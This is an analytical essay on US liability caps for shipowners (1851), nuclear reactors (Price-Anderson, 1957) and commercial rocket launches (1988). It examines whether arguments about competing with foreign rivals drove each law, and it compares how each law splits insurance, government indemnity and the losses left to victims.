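The statute did not say when to value the ship. English courts, applying similar laws, used its value just before the accident, so an owner whose ship sank still owed that sum. In *Norwich Company v. Wright* (1871), the U.S. Supreme Court instead counted only what remained after the voyage, so an owner owed nothing if nothing remained. The Court concluded that Congress had meant to adopt this rule from continental European law, because the American act let an owner end all claims by handing over the vessel, an option found in continental law but in no English statute.

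In 1886 the U.S. Supreme Court decided by five votes to four that an owner's insurance payout was not part of the ship's value either. The dissent printed with *The Great Western* describes how the ruling affected the three collision cases before the justices.

| Ship at fault | Losses claimed | Paid to claimants | Insurance the owner collected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Scotland* | $255,048 | $4,928 | $299,867 |
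| *Great Western* | $7,023 | $1,796 | £34,000 |
| *City of Norwich* | Over $26,657 | $1,492 after the owner's costs | $49,283 |

The *Great Western* is the oddest of the three cases. In March 1876 it hit a Norwegian bark, and afterward the ship was still worth about $150,000, twenty times the damage to the bark. Later the same day its crew carelessly ran it aground on Long Island. Because the voyage ended with the wreck, the grounding eliminated most of what the owners owed for the collision.

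Justice Matthews, for the four dissenters, wrote that this reading put "a premium on" a ship's destruction. Springer (1936), in *Amendments to the Federal Law Limiting the Liability of Shipowners*, adds that it rewarded owners for staying away from their ships, since an owner who knew nothing could limit liability. She quotes a federal judge who found it illogical that an owner who delegated making a ship seaworthy might keep the cap, while one who tried to do it personally might lose it. Both arguments are about incentives, and neither Matthews nor Springer measured whether ships became less safe. But Springer's argument is hard to answer, because the act made inspection legally risky for the person best placed to order repairs.

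### What supporters said about Britain

The act followed an 1848 Supreme Court ruling against the owners of the steamer *Lexington*, which burned on Long Island Sound in 1840 (Crowe 1979, *Kinds of Losses Subject to Limitation*). The Court held them liable for about $18,000 in coin lost aboard, despite a contract that was supposed to exempt them. The ruling alarmed shipowners, and Hannibal Hamlin of Maine, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, took charge of a bill to limit their liability.

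Springer, citing the *Congressional Globe*, reports that supporters repeatedly told the Senate that the 1851 act followed the English law of the day and was meant merely to put the American merchant marine on an equal footing with Britain's. The four U.S. Supreme Court justices who dissented in 1886 also went back to the debates, but they wrote that only the fire clause drew any comment, and that senators alluded to English legislation along with the statutes of Massachusetts and Maine. Both accounts can be true if senators cited English law mainly to defend the fire clause, which had an English model from 1786.

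Both accounts are secondhand, and each supported its writer's argument. The dissenters wanted to show that Congress had given no thought to the continental rule, while Springer wanted to show that it had promised to keep pace with Britain and then failed to. Still, they agree that English law was part of the debate.

This counts as mild race framing. The supporters named a rival and implied that its shipowners enjoyed an advantage, but they asked for equality, and no senator in either account predicts that Britain would pull ahead. This evidence belongs in the middle of the scale, with sponsors' floor statements, and is enough to establish that parity with Britain was a public reason for the bill.

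It is much less clear whether the argument about rivalry with Britain moved votes. Voteview's *31st Congress > Senate > Vote 430*, from a database of roll calls, gives the result on February 27, 1851 as 28 to 21. Four switched votes would have defeated the bill, so an argument that persuaded only a few senators could have been decisive, but the tally doesn't show which argument was.

The text of the act partly supports both explanations, the *Lexington* case and competition with Britain. It has no findings and mentions no foreign country. Its first two sections deal with fire and with valuables that a shipper failed to declare, which fits the *Lexington* case, but both also follow the English law of 1786. The original act excluded vessels in inland navigation, as a drafter worried about British competition might have done, since British ships did not compete on the Mississippi. But it covered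 coastal steamers like the *Lexington*, whose trade federal law already reserved for American ships. It also protected "any ship or vessel," whatever its flag. In 1886 Congress extended the cap to canal boats, barges and river craft, which the comparison with Britain did not justify.

The race argument grew stronger in later accounts of the law. Supporters in 1851 had asked only for equal terms with foreign shipowners. In 1871 the U.S. Supreme Court said the law's great object was to encourage shipbuilding by attracting capital, because the people willing to work ships seldom had the money to build them. That reason does not depend on foreign competition. In *The Main v. Williams* (1894), the Court gave two causes, the shipowners' "uneasiness" after the *Lexington* ruling and the wish for equality with other maritime nations. In *Maryland Casualty Co. v. Cushing* (1954), four justices described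 a law meant to give American owners "a favorable position" in "the competition for world trade."

According to the report of an 1860 U.S. Supreme Court case, England passed its first cap in 1734 because a ruling had alarmed shipowners, and the cap put English ships on an equal footing with foreign ones. The parity argument was over a century old when senators made it. In both countries a lost lawsuit seems to have prompted the law, and the foreign example gave legislators a respectable reason to act and a text to copy.

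### Britain changes its law

If Congress had mainly wanted parity with Britain, it should have acted again in 1862, when Parliament stopped basing the limit on the ship's value. *British Concepts of Limitation of Liability* explains that Parliament instead set the limit at £15 per ton of the ship where people had died or been hurt, and £8 per ton otherwise. The limit was the same whether the ship survived or sank. Congress kept the 1851 formula for another 73 years, and the courts meanwhile read it in the owners' favor. Although a lost shipment of coin had prompted the law, the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed in 1889 that death and injury claims, like property claims, had to go into the owner's limitation case, which limited what drowned passengers' families could collect.

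The 1862 act also let foreign ships use the British limit, and American courts let foreign ships use the American one. The *Great Western* was British, as was the *Titanic*, which sank in 1912. The *Titanic*'s owner asked an American court to apply the American cap. The trial judge held that British law governed the amount, but the Supreme Court reversed that ruling in 1914. For a ship of about 46,000 tons, the British rule would have allowed claims of up to roughly £690,000. Under the American rule, the fund was little more than the value of some recovered lifeboats and the fares. Supporters had defended the American act as a way to match British law, but it gave a British company better terms than British law did.

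### The *Morro Castle* and the amendments of 1935 and 1936

The liner *Morro Castle* burned off the New Jersey coast on September 8, 1934, killing 135 people. Its owners petitioned to limit their total liability for deaths, injuries and property to $20,000, which would be about $148 per death even if none of it went to injuries or property.

Springer credits public anger and a long newspaper campaign with the amendments that followed. For seagoing vessels, Congress set a minimum fund of $60 per ton for death and injury claims. In those claims, it also treated whatever the captain knew at or before the start of a voyage as the owner's knowledge, so an owner could no longer keep the cap by pleading ignorance of a defect the captain knew about.

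The House committee explained the minimum using the example of a 1,000-ton ship whose remains are worth $20,000, facing $60,000 in injury claims and $20,000 in cargo claims. Under the old law, the injured would have received $15,000 and the cargo owners $5,000. Under the new law, the cargo owners would still receive $5,000, but the shipowner would have to pay another $45,000 so that the injured received their full $60,000. Springer estimates that the limit for the *Morro Castle* would have been about $700,000, 35 times what the ship's owners had offered.

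Shipowners fought the change and won part of what they wanted. Just before the 1935 bill passed, someone inserted the word "actual" before "knowledge" without telling the bill's proponents, which would have let owners keep the cap when they or their captains had merely failed to discover a danger. Congress removed the word in 1936 but kept the exemptions from the minimum fund for tugs, towboats, barges, tankers, fishing vessels, yachts, and ships on the Great Lakes and rivers. When the towboat *Jane Smith* capsized in Louisiana in 1950, the owner and charterer put its value at $25,000. Split equally among the six victims, that would have come to about $4,200 each.

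### From 1984 to the Baltimore bridge

Congress raised the minimum sevenfold in 1984, to $420 per ton. Consumer prices had risen about seven and a half times since 1935, so the new minimum was worth slightly less in real terms than the original.

Congress left the cap unchanged after one later disaster and narrowed it after another. When the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 workers, its owner Transocean sought to limit its liability to about $27 million. The trade publication Marine Link reported calls to amend or repeal the act, but a Senate bill to exempt the deaths and injuries from the cap died in committee. In September 2019 the dive boat *Conception* burned off California, killing 34 people, and the owners' petition valued the wreck at zero. Bills introduced in 2021 would have removed the cap for small passenger vessels, retroactive to the day of the fire.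 They died in committee, but Congress put the change into the annual defense law in December 2022 without the retroactive part, so it did not help the families whose loss had prompted it.

The cap's largest recent test began on March 26, 2024, when the container ship *Dali* lost power and brought down Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge, killing six road workers. Six days later its owner, Grace Ocean Private, and its manager, Synergy Marine Group, both based in Singapore, asked a federal court in Maryland to limit their liability to about $43.6 million. The figure was not close to zero because the *Dali* stayed afloat. In October 2024 the companies agreed to pay the federal government about $102 million for its response costs, more than double the limit they had requested for all claims. That agreement did not settle Maryland's claim for the bridge or the claims of the workers' families.

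### Whether the original reason survived

The argument from foreign competition failed once foreign owners could use the cap too. If a Singaporean owner and an American owner can both invoke it in Baltimore, it gives neither an edge over the other there. Springer similarly argued that the higher liability in the amendments Congress had just passed did not handicap American owners, because foreign ships in American waters faced it too. Still, a ship that calls mostly at American ports benefits more from the American cap than one that seldom does. That gives American owners a reason to value the cap, though a much weaker one than supporters gave in 1851.

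The argument about capital has also lost force. In 1871 the U.S. Supreme Court compared the act to the protection that shareholders in a corporation already had. Someone who owned a share of a ship directly could be ruined by the captain's mistake. A cap could prevent that, but so can incorporating the shipping company or buying insurance. By 1954 the Court was quoting Judge Learned Hand's remark that "substantially all maritime risks are insured."

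The better modern case for the act is that it brings every claim from one accident into one court, which has little to do with competing with Britain. Charles Haight made this case to a House committee in 1936 on behalf of a foreign company, the French Line. If a wave injured 20 passengers who lived anywhere from Maine to Texas and they sued separately, he explained, one court might find the line negligent and another might not, one might award $1,500 and another $45,000, and the crew could spend two or three years traveling to testify. The four justices in *Cushing* added that a single proceeding protects victims from each other, since the first to sue can't use up the insurance before the rest arrive.

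Haight's argument for a single proceeding is persuasive, but a court could gather the claims without capping them. The main argument for the cap itself is insurance. Witnesses in 1936 said that the price and even the availability of insurance depended on limited liability. Other seafaring countries have reached a similar view, and many belong to an international convention that lets owners limit what they pay, though the United States has not joined it. Insurers do need some idea of the worst case, and a limit per ton provides one before the ship leaves port. That limit also does not shrink if the ship sinks. The insurance argument therefore supports a cap like the one Britain adopted in 1862 much better than the formula Congress chose in 1851.

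## Nuclear power and the 1957 cap on accident damages

Insurance was also the main argument for the next federal liability shield, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The act capped what the nuclear industry would owe after a reactor accident and committed the government to pay most of the sum below the cap. Members of Congress often argued in those years that the country was in a race over atomic energy, but they did so mainly to support two other bills, the 1954 law that let private firms build reactors and a 1956 proposal for the government to build more itself.

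### Why Congress let private firms build reactors

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, only the government could own reactors or their fuel. A new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), ran the nuclear program and worked mostly on weapons. By 1953 its research had made a working power plant feasible, and utilities were asking to invest.

According to *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), a book by two Nuclear Regulatory Commission historians, the United States seemed at least a generation away from needing nuclear electricity, and the urgency to develop it came mostly from concern for American prestige and leadership. Britain was making quick progress with reactors, and officials worried even more that the Soviet Union would pull ahead. In 1953, AEC commissioner Thomas Murray spoke of a "nuclear power race" and warned that countries short of energy would drift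 toward the Soviet Union if it won. Chet Holifield, a California Democrat on Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, said that "the United States will not take second place in the contest."

These statements are race framing in the full sense, and they helped pass the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which ended the government monopoly. *Nuclear Power* (Green 1973) also lists foreign competition among the reasons for the law, along with the belief that private enterprise would cut costs and reluctance to leave an "island of socialism" in the American economy. Green had worked on the drafting as an AEC lawyer. But people could want to win the race without supporting private ownership. Holifield opposed the 1954 act because he thought firms would not invest without large subsidies.

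The act did not limit liability. It even required firms that leased nuclear fuel from the government to hold the government harmless for any damage. Green recalls at least a tacit understanding that nobody would raise the liability problem while the bill was pending, in case it alarmed the public. He was a critic of the industry by the time he wrote this, but he found only one mention of the problem in the published record, which supports his account.

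### Why the firms then held back

Industry executives met to discuss insurance within weeks of the signing. In March 1955 the AEC gave ten insurance executives access to its records and plants. They reported that a catastrophe was unlikely but could do more damage than anything then known in industry. Insurers responded by forming three pools, which together offered a little over $60 million of cover per plant. Before that, no American industry had been able to buy more than $15 million. Reactor builders and utilities said that one bad accident could still bankrupt them.

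It is hard to tell how many companies would have given up their reactor projects without a law. In 1955 Consolidated Edison of New York said that the lack of insurance would not delay its reactor. In January 1956 an expert panel told Congress that the problem would not stop any substantial project for two or three years, and it called a federal insurance program a threat to private enterprise. Two months later Consolidated Edison said it would build its reactor but would not load fuel without a solution. After the first indemnity bill failed that summer, AEC chairman Lewis Strauss told his colleagues that firms had assured him the delay would not hold up their work. In March 1957 Francis McCune of General Electric told the Joint Committee that without a law his company would stop work on the Dresden plant in Illinois.

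Green gives another reason for doubt. Many of the same companies took on extremely hazardous government contracts without comparable protection, perhaps because they depended on the government's business. He thinks nuclear firms could demand more because Congress had committed itself in 1954 to developing nuclear power quickly and through private enterprise. If he is right, rivalry with Britain and the Soviet Union contributed to the 1957 shield indirectly, by helping to produce the commitment that gave the firms their bargaining power.

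### Two bills and two arguments

In 1956 the Joint Committee approved both the Price-Anderson bill and the Gore-Holifield bill, which directed the AEC to build several prototype reactors itself. Supporters of Gore-Holifield relied heavily on the argument that the country was in a race. Senator Albert Gore of Tennessee described "a race in which anything other than victory is a disastrous defeat," and Holifield called for a crash government effort. The Eisenhower administration answered that private industry was best suited to develop atomic power. The Senate passed Gore-Holifield, but the House voted 203 to 191 to send it back to committee, and the Democratic leadership then declined to bring up Price-Anderson.

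The Joint Committee's Democrats regarded the two bills as parts of one program, so some of them probably supported indemnity with the Soviet Union in mind. But the indemnity hearings of 1956 and 1957, as Mazuzan and Walker describe them, were about how much cover the insurance pools could offer, what form government help should take and how much damage an accident could do. A Columbia University study written for an industry group said that firms' reluctance to proceed threatened the "vital national interest" in atomic power, an argument that doesn't depend on other countries having reactors.

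Holifield, one of the most persistent advocates of racing, was the only committee member to dissent from Price-Anderson in 1956 or 1957. *Nuclear Power and the Price-Anderson Act* (1990) summarizes his 1956 dissent as an objection to subsidizing the industry, though the passages Mazuzan and Walker quote are mainly about safety. In them he noted that "hardheaded insurance companies" would not write full cover, and warned that the bill gambled with lives as well as money. In his written dissent of 1957 he attacked the subsidy, arguing that if the risks were negligible, the government had no reason to assume them, and if they were real, the reactors belonged at isolated government sites. In the House debate that year he said that the money mattered little and that he was thinking of the danger to human lives. But in 1965, as chairman of the Joint Committee, he defended the act, apparently for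 reasons unrelated to any foreign rival. He had come to think that the industry had behaved responsibly and gained no unfair advantage.

The House passed the bill by voice vote in July 1957, after a debate in which it struggled to keep a quorum. The Senate passed it in August without debate. *Public Law 85-256* (1957) says the government may pay part of the damages and limit liability "to protect the public and to encourage the development of the atomic energy industry," and that this serves the general welfare and "the common defense and security." Statutory findings are the strongest kind of evidence, but this one doesn't mention a rival country. The reference to defense is a national security argument that would apply equally if no other country were building power reactors.

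The operative clauses closely match the insurance problem. The government's indemnity began where private insurance stopped. The AEC could extend it only to plants licensed before August 1967, by which time the committee hoped insurers would know enough to offer a sound program of their own. None of these provisions depended on what Britain or the Soviet Union did. The race argument therefore did much more to open the industry than to shield it from liability.

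### $560 million against a $7 billion accident

The owner of a large reactor had to carry the maximum private insurance available, then $60 million. The Atomic Energy Commission promised to cover up to $500 million more. The law capped total liability at $560 million, and if claims exceeded that, a federal court would divide the money among the claimants. The cap protected everyone who might be liable, including the reactor's designers and parts suppliers. It would also have covered an airline if one of its planes was badly maintained and crashed into the plant.

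The $500 million figure had no technical basis. James Ramey, the Joint Committee's staff director, proposed it as the halfway point between zero and a billion dollars. Senator Anderson, a former insurance executive, accepted it because he feared that budget-minded members would reject an unlimited commitment. The AEC had asked for an indemnity with no ceiling, and one of its officials testified that any particular figure had "no sound basis." The AEC's version would have protected firms just as well and paid victims in full. So the firms' need for protection can't explain the limit on what victims could recover, which protected the Treasury.

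In March 1957, while the bill was pending, the AEC received a damage estimate it had commissioned from Brookhaven National Laboratory. Researchers there imagined a reactor of 100 to 200 megawatts about 30 miles from a large city. In the worst case they considered, half of the reactor's radioactive fission products escaped in unfavorable weather.

| | Amount | Share of worst-case property damage |
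| --- | --- | --- |
| Private insurance | $60 million | 0.9% |
| Government indemnity | $500 million | 7.1% |
| Most that victims could recover | $560 million | 8% |
| Property damage in the worst case | About $7 billion | 100% |

The worst case also included up to 3,400 deaths and 43,000 injuries, which are not counted in the $7 billion. In favorable conditions, the same release might have killed nobody and caused $500,000 in damage. The few experts willing to guess put each reactor's yearly chance of a major release between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, but the researchers warned that these numbers had "no demonstrable basis in fact." Strauss cited the study in support of the bill, while Holifield used it to argue against passage. Green writes that the sponsors faced a dilemma because the law made sense only if the risk was extraordinary, but saying so could frighten the public away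 from nuclear power.

Under the 1957 arrangement, insurers and the government paid the claims even below the cap, and the owner paid only an insurance premium and a government fee. Green argues that this gave the owner less reason to build far from cities, keep plants small and avoid cutting costs on safety. The point about location fits the earlier arithmetic on caps, because distance from a city reduces the damage from an accident without making it less likely. Utilities already wanted plants near their customers to save on transmission.

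An early AEC rule of thumb for government reactors would have required about 17 miles of controlled land around a 1,000-megawatt plant. By the mid-1950s, designers were relying on containment buildings instead, which let them build closer to towns. This change began before Price-Anderson, so the act did not cause it, though it did remove one reason for owners to resist it. Green does not think the act allowed owners to be reckless, given how strictly the AEC regulated them. Neither he nor Mazuzan and Walker measure the act's effect on safety.

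### A regulator with a duty to promote

How much the lost liability mattered depended on how well the AEC regulated the industry. The 1954 act had given the agency two conflicting jobs, encouraging the nuclear industry and protecting the public from it. In 1956 the AEC approved construction of an experimental breeder reactor backed by Detroit Edison and other companies. Labor unions challenged the permit, and Senator Anderson began asking whether the agency should lose one of its two roles.

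AEC staff answered that a separate regulator would struggle to recruit experts, lose daily contact with the agency's scientists, and disrupt a "smoothly working government-industry partnership." Critics were worried about a partnership much like that. In its own study, the Joint Committee found the case against separation fairly persuasive while the industry was young, and Congress did not split the agency.

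Anderson won three safeguards in the Price-Anderson Act. The law made the AEC's panel of outside safety advisers permanent, required the panel to review and report publicly on every power reactor application, and required a public hearing on each one. The AEC had opposed these changes but accepted them to get the indemnity. So although the 1957 act weakened the pressure from lawsuits, it strengthened outside scrutiny of the regulator. Private insurers also kept some influence, since they still covered the first $60 million and based their premiums on a reactor's type, size, location and containment.

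The conflict between the AEC's duties to promote and regulate nuclear power showed again in 1965, when the Price-Anderson Act came up for renewal. Brookhaven had begun updating its damage estimate for the larger reactors utilities were now ordering. The AEC did not publish the results. Its chairman told the Joint Committee only that damages would be no lower than the 1957 estimate and might be "substantially more." The working papers came out in 1973, after lawyers and environmentalists pressed for them. The AEC may have had doubts about the unfinished study, but its duty to promote reactors also gave it an obvious reason to withhold the results.

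Congress abolished the AEC in 1974. It gave responsibility for safety to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and responsibility for development to a separate agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

### From the government's money to the industry's

The House renewed the act in 1965 by 337 votes to 30, extending it to plants licensed before August 1977. The total stayed at $560 million, and each increase in private insurance now reduced the government's share.

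The 1957 act left victims to prove fault under state law, which could be difficult if the accident destroyed the evidence. In 1966 Congress made owners and their insurers waive most defenses after an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence," meaning a large release that the AEC judged likely to cause substantial harm off the site. Victims then would not have to prove negligence, and defendants could not use the victims' own carelessness as a defense. Victims could also sue up to three years after discovering an injury, but no more than ten years after the accident, a limit Congress later raised to 20. They still had to prove that the radiation caused their illness. Congress could have written strict liability into the law, but the Joint Committee worried that strict liability would stimulate public fear, and the industry preferred waivers. Green calls that reasoning "disingenuous" because the whole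 act already singled out nuclear power for special rules.

In 1975 Congress changed who would pay for a nuclear accident. According to the White House's *12/31/75 HR8631 Price-Anderson Act Amendments* (1975), private insurance then covered $125 million of the $560 million cap and the government covered the other $435 million. The amendments replaced the government's share with a charge on the owners of all large reactors, who would each pay up to $5 million per reactor if an accident exceeded the damaged plant's own insurance. The government's share shrank as new reactors opened, and it reached zero in 1982. After that, the cap rose with every new reactor, because its owner would also contribute. The charge gave owners some reason to care how well their competitors ran their plants, though $5 million is a small sum for a utility.

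People living near a planned Duke Power plant, an environmental group, and a labor organization challenged the cap, and a federal trial court in North Carolina ruled it unconstitutional. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling without dissent in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). According to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Reitze and Rowe, 1987), the Court held that Congress could rationally limit liability to promote nuclear power and could choose the amount. The Court also rejected the argument that the cap encouraged carelessness, relying on independent regulation to ensure safety.

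Nine months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and in April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. The American cap was about $700 million when Reitze and Rowe wrote. They calculated that it had grown 25% in 30 years while the cost of living rose 278%, so keeping pace with prices would have required a cap of about $2.1 billion. Congress raised it to about $7.3 billion in 1988, according to *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act* (Brown, 2021), which was written for a group of nuclear contractors.

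The accidents were one of several causes. Congress had to reconsider the law because the authority to cover new plants was due to expire in August 1987. The Joint Committee, which Green considered uniquely eager to expand nuclear power, had been abolished in 1977, and five other committees reviewed the renewal. Even environmental groups saw some value in a heavily revised act, because it could guarantee more money than a bankrupt utility would have.

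### The renewals of 2005 and 2024

Congress took longer to renew the act the next time. The NRC's authority to cover new reactors lapsed for more than six months from August 2002, and again from the end of 2003 until August 2005, when Congress extended it through 2025. Existing plants stayed covered during both lapses.

In 2024 Congress extended the authority by 40 years, to December 31, 2065, as part of a large spending law. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) presents the case for and against the act as a dispute over subsidy and secure compensation, and mentions neither China nor Russia. Members may still have raised either country in 2024, but votes on a spending package would be weak evidence of whether the argument persuaded anyone.

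The Congressional Research Service gives these amounts for an accident at a large reactor as of February 2025:

| Source of money | Who pays | Most available |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insurance on the damaged plant's site | Private insurers | $500 million |
| Charge of about $158 million on each of 95 reactors | All owners of large reactors | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge of 5% on those payments | The same owners | About $0.8 billion |
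| Total | | About $16.3 billion |

Congress would have to decide whether to pay for anything above that, and the act does not specify where the money would come from.

### Subsidy or secure payment

Critics have called the act a subsidy since Holifield's dissent. Its defenders long replied that owners paid a fee for the indemnity and that the government had paid out almost nothing. According to Green, the owner of the Maine Yankee plant was to pay $250,000 a year in about 1972 for $95 million of private insurance, and $73,500 a year for $465 million of government indemnity. The private insurance cost about 17 times as much per million dollars of cover.

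In 1957 insurers had set a minimum price of $1,000 a year for each million dollars of power reactor cover, even for upper layers, which should be cheaper because only a very large accident would reach them. At that rate $465 million of cover would have cost $465,000 a year, more than six times the government's fee. The comparison is rough, because insurers promised to refund much of their premiums if losses stayed low and would not sell that much cover at any price. Still, it makes the claim that there was no subsidy hard to defend. The absence of payouts does little to support that claim, because cover has value even in years without an accident.

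Taxpayers are no longer liable for the first several hundred million dollars of damages from an accident at a large reactor, and reactor owners collectively bear losses up to $16.3 billion. The remaining subsidy is the cap on owners' liability above that sum, which benefits them only in an extreme accident. Damages from the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, where three reactors released radiation, have passed $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service puts the American limit for a comparable three-reactor accident at $47.8 billion, so victims and taxpayers could still face more than $40 billion of losses.

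The charge still gives owners only a weak incentive to be careful, because an owner whose reactor melts down owes the same amount per reactor as an owner on the other side of the country. Carelessness costs the responsible owner more than the others mainly through the loss of its plant and higher premiums. Reitze and Rowe think a utility's investment in its plant gives it a substantial incentive to be careful, but they doubt that the same holds for the firms that build plants. Those firms have no comparable investment at risk, and the act protects them too.

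The act probably gives victims of a major accident more than unlimited liability for a single owner would, and this is its defenders' best argument. The cap is $16.3 billion, and the entire industry must contribute. Without the act, victims could collect only from the plant's insurance, which was $160 million in 1987, and from whatever the utility was worth. A utility that had just lost its largest asset might be bankrupt. Under the 1851 shipping act, by contrast, the fund could shrink to almost nothing when the ship sank.

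There is less evidence that payment is fast. Three Mile Island is the main American test. The Congressional Research Service, citing the NRC, puts total payments at about $71 million in current dollars, all covered by the damaged plant's own insurance. *Nuclear Power and the Price-Anderson Act* earlier put compensated losses at about $28 million, most of it from a class-action settlement. Four years after the accident, and two years after that settlement, people with losses had received only about $2.3 million, while the lawyers who arranged it had received more than $2.5 million. These figures suggest that payment was slow, though ordinary lawsuits might have taken even longer.

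A larger accident would bring a further delay, because owners need not pay more than $24.7 million per reactor each year and collecting the full amount would take almost seven years. The act allows emergency payments before claims are settled. People who developed cancer decades later would have the most difficulty recovering damages, because they would still have to prove what caused it. Reitze and Rowe point to a trial over fallout from nuclear weapons tests in Nevada, in which the court heard 24 people's claims and awarded damages to 10 of them.

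Congress has kept the 1957 terms almost unchanged for small reactors. A plant whose reactors each produce less than 100 megawatts needs at most $74 million of private insurance, the government pays claims above the required coverage, and liability is still capped at $560 million. NuScale has designed a plant with up to six 77-megawatt reactors, and one policy would cover all six. Because prices have risen roughly tenfold since 1957, victims of an accident there could recover only about a tenth of what Congress originally promised, in real terms.

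## Government indemnity and delayed safety rules for commercial rockets

In 1988 Congress promised to pay for some of the damage that private rocket launches might cause, as it had done for nuclear plants in 1957. The 1988 promise is the clearest case of race framing among the federal liability shields. Launch companies told Congress that European, Soviet and Chinese rockets had government backing, and that American firms could not compete without similar help. In 2004 Congress added a separate protection, which bars most federal safety rules for people aboard private spacecraft.

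### The hearings of 1987 and 1988

After the *Challenger* accident in 1986, the Reagan administration stopped flying commercial and foreign satellites on NASA's Space Shuttle. While the Shuttle was grounded for about two years, Arianespace, a government-backed European company, gained the dominant share of the market. American companies could apply for launch licenses under a 1984 law, but by November 1988 the Department of Transportation had not issued any.

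The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which now licenses launches for that department, reviewed the debate in *Liability Risk-Sharing Regime For U.S. Commercial Space Transportation* (2002). Launch firms testified that they had to "bet the company" on every launch or stay out of the business. The 1984 law required insurance but put no limit on what a firm might owe. The firms needed Air Force launch sites, and the Air Force made the firms responsible for harm to the public. Insurance was expensive and didn't cover the possible losses. The broker Alexander & Alexander explained that insurers need many similar events to spread a risk, and there were very few launches.

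The firms' foreign rivals didn't face this problem, because their governments subsidized launches and accepted the liability. The claim that rivals escape a burden is often the least supported part of a race argument, but here there was good evidence for it. That evidence didn't show that indemnity was the right remedy, and several people at the hearings doubted that it was.

The administration wanted a private launch industry but opposed indemnity. It proposed a limit on damages for non-economic harm, such as pain and suffering, along with an insurance pool. Critics said a pool would not work with so few companies and only 20 to 30 launches a year open to international competition. Bill Nelson of Florida, who chaired the House subcommittee, said that changes to tort law were outside the subcommittee's jurisdiction and too controversial to solve the immediate problem.

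Senator Ernest Hollings, chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, was deeply concerned about foreign competition but still had "serious reservations" about the bill. He questioned why launch companies should get indemnity when other industries did not, and whether the country should be promoting a commercial launch industry at all while other governments subsidized theirs.

Joel Greenberg, president of Princeton Synergetics, went further and testified that indemnity had no bearing on international competitiveness. He argued that it was only one part of the support foreign governments gave their rockets, and that American rockets would eventually be unable to compete with rockets backed by that full package. He expected that the U.S. government would then have to subsidize American rockets or change how it divided the work with private firms. If he was right, the rivalry was real, but indemnity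 was too small a remedy to affect it.

### What Congress enacted

The bill became law in November 1988 as the *Commercial Space Launch Act Amendments of 1988*. In its findings, Congress declared that the government should promote the launch industry "in order to continue United States aerospace preeminence" and that the country "must maintain a competitive edge" in commercial space transportation. Neither the nuclear act nor the shipping act has findings like these. The findings name no rival, but speakers at the hearings did. Together, the findings and hearings are strong evidence that Congress accepted the race argument as a public reason for the law.

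The race argument is harder to tie to the indemnity itself. The "competitive edge" finding is about continued research on rocket components. The indemnity resembles NASA's earlier arrangement for Shuttle customers, who typically bought $500 million of insurance for a single satellite and could get government protection above that. The indemnity also covers foreign companies that launch from the United States, which a drafter concerned only with American firms might have excluded.

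The government had another reason to be involved in launch liability, one that did not depend on foreign competition. Two treaties, from 1967 and 1972, make the United States liable to other countries for damage from launches on its territory, including private ones. The insurance that Congress required protects the government as well as the company.

The race argument therefore helps explain why Congress wanted to rescue the launch industry, but the insurance shortage better explains the form of the rescue. The hearings do not show how many votes either argument changed.

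### Who pays after an accident

The act divides claims by the public into three layers. The launch company must first buy insurance up to the "maximum probable loss," the government's estimate of the most damage an accident is reasonably likely to cause. The requirement cannot exceed $500 million, or the most insurers will sell at a reasonable price if that is less. Above the required insurance, the government may pay up to $1.5 billion in 1988 dollars. The company is responsible for anything beyond that.

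The table applies these rules to an imaginary accident that causes $4 billion of harm. It uses figures from *Commercial Space Launches* (2012), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. At the time, the average insurance requirement was $99 million, and the government's limit, adjusted for inflation, was about $2.7 billion.

| Layer | Who pays | Share of a $4 billion loss |
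| --- | --- | --- |
| Required insurance | The company's insurers | $99 million |
| Indemnity | The government, if Congress appropriates the money | $2.7 billion |
| Remainder | The launch company | About $1.2 billion |

Unlike the nuclear law, the 1988 Act does not cap what victims can recover. They can pursue the company for the last $1.2 billion, although a small launch firm might not have that much. The government indemnity does not cover the company's willful misconduct. Like a cap, the indemnity leaves the company little financial reason to contain an accident once losses exceed its insurance, unless losses might also exceed the indemnity and make the company liable again.

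The government's promise also depends on Congress, which must appropriate money before the government has any legal liability, according to GAO. If a court indicates that claims may exceed the required insurance, the president has 90 days to send Congress a compensation plan. The Senate has special procedures for considering the plan quickly, but Congress can refuse to fund it. Some insurers told GAO that they expected the government to pay anyway.

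The act also requires mutual waivers of claims among the launch company, its contractors, its customers and the government. Each party bears its own property losses and is responsible for injuries to its own employees, even if another party was at fault. If a rocket explodes with a satellite aboard, the satellite's owner cannot sue the launch company. The government waives claims only for losses above the amount of insurance that the company must buy for government property, which is at most $100 million.

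These waivers spare the parties from insuring against one another's claims, which leaves more of a small insurance market to cover harm to the public. They also work much like immunity, and they prevent lawsuits in which one party could force another to disclose what went wrong. The waivers have probably affected more losses than the indemnity has, because launch failures usually destroy rockets and satellites without hurting bystanders.

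### Has the government ever paid?

A later GAO testimony, also titled *Commercial Space Launches* (2014), reported that no claim from the public had exceeded a launch company's private insurance by February 2014, so the government had paid nothing under the indemnity. The Congressional Research Service's June 2025 account of the scheme, *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations*, mentions no payment since. GAO's 2012 report found that no FAA-licensed launch since 1989 had caused casualties or substantial property damage among the public. Orbital launches took place over the ocean, away from dense cities.

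Despite that record, the promise could cost the government money. In 2012 GAO questioned how the FAA calculated the insurance requirement, which determines where the government's share begins. The FAA assumed a cost of $3 million for each person killed or injured, a figure it had not changed since 1988, and added 50% for property damage. By that formula, the average requirement of $99 million would cover an accident with 22 casualties.

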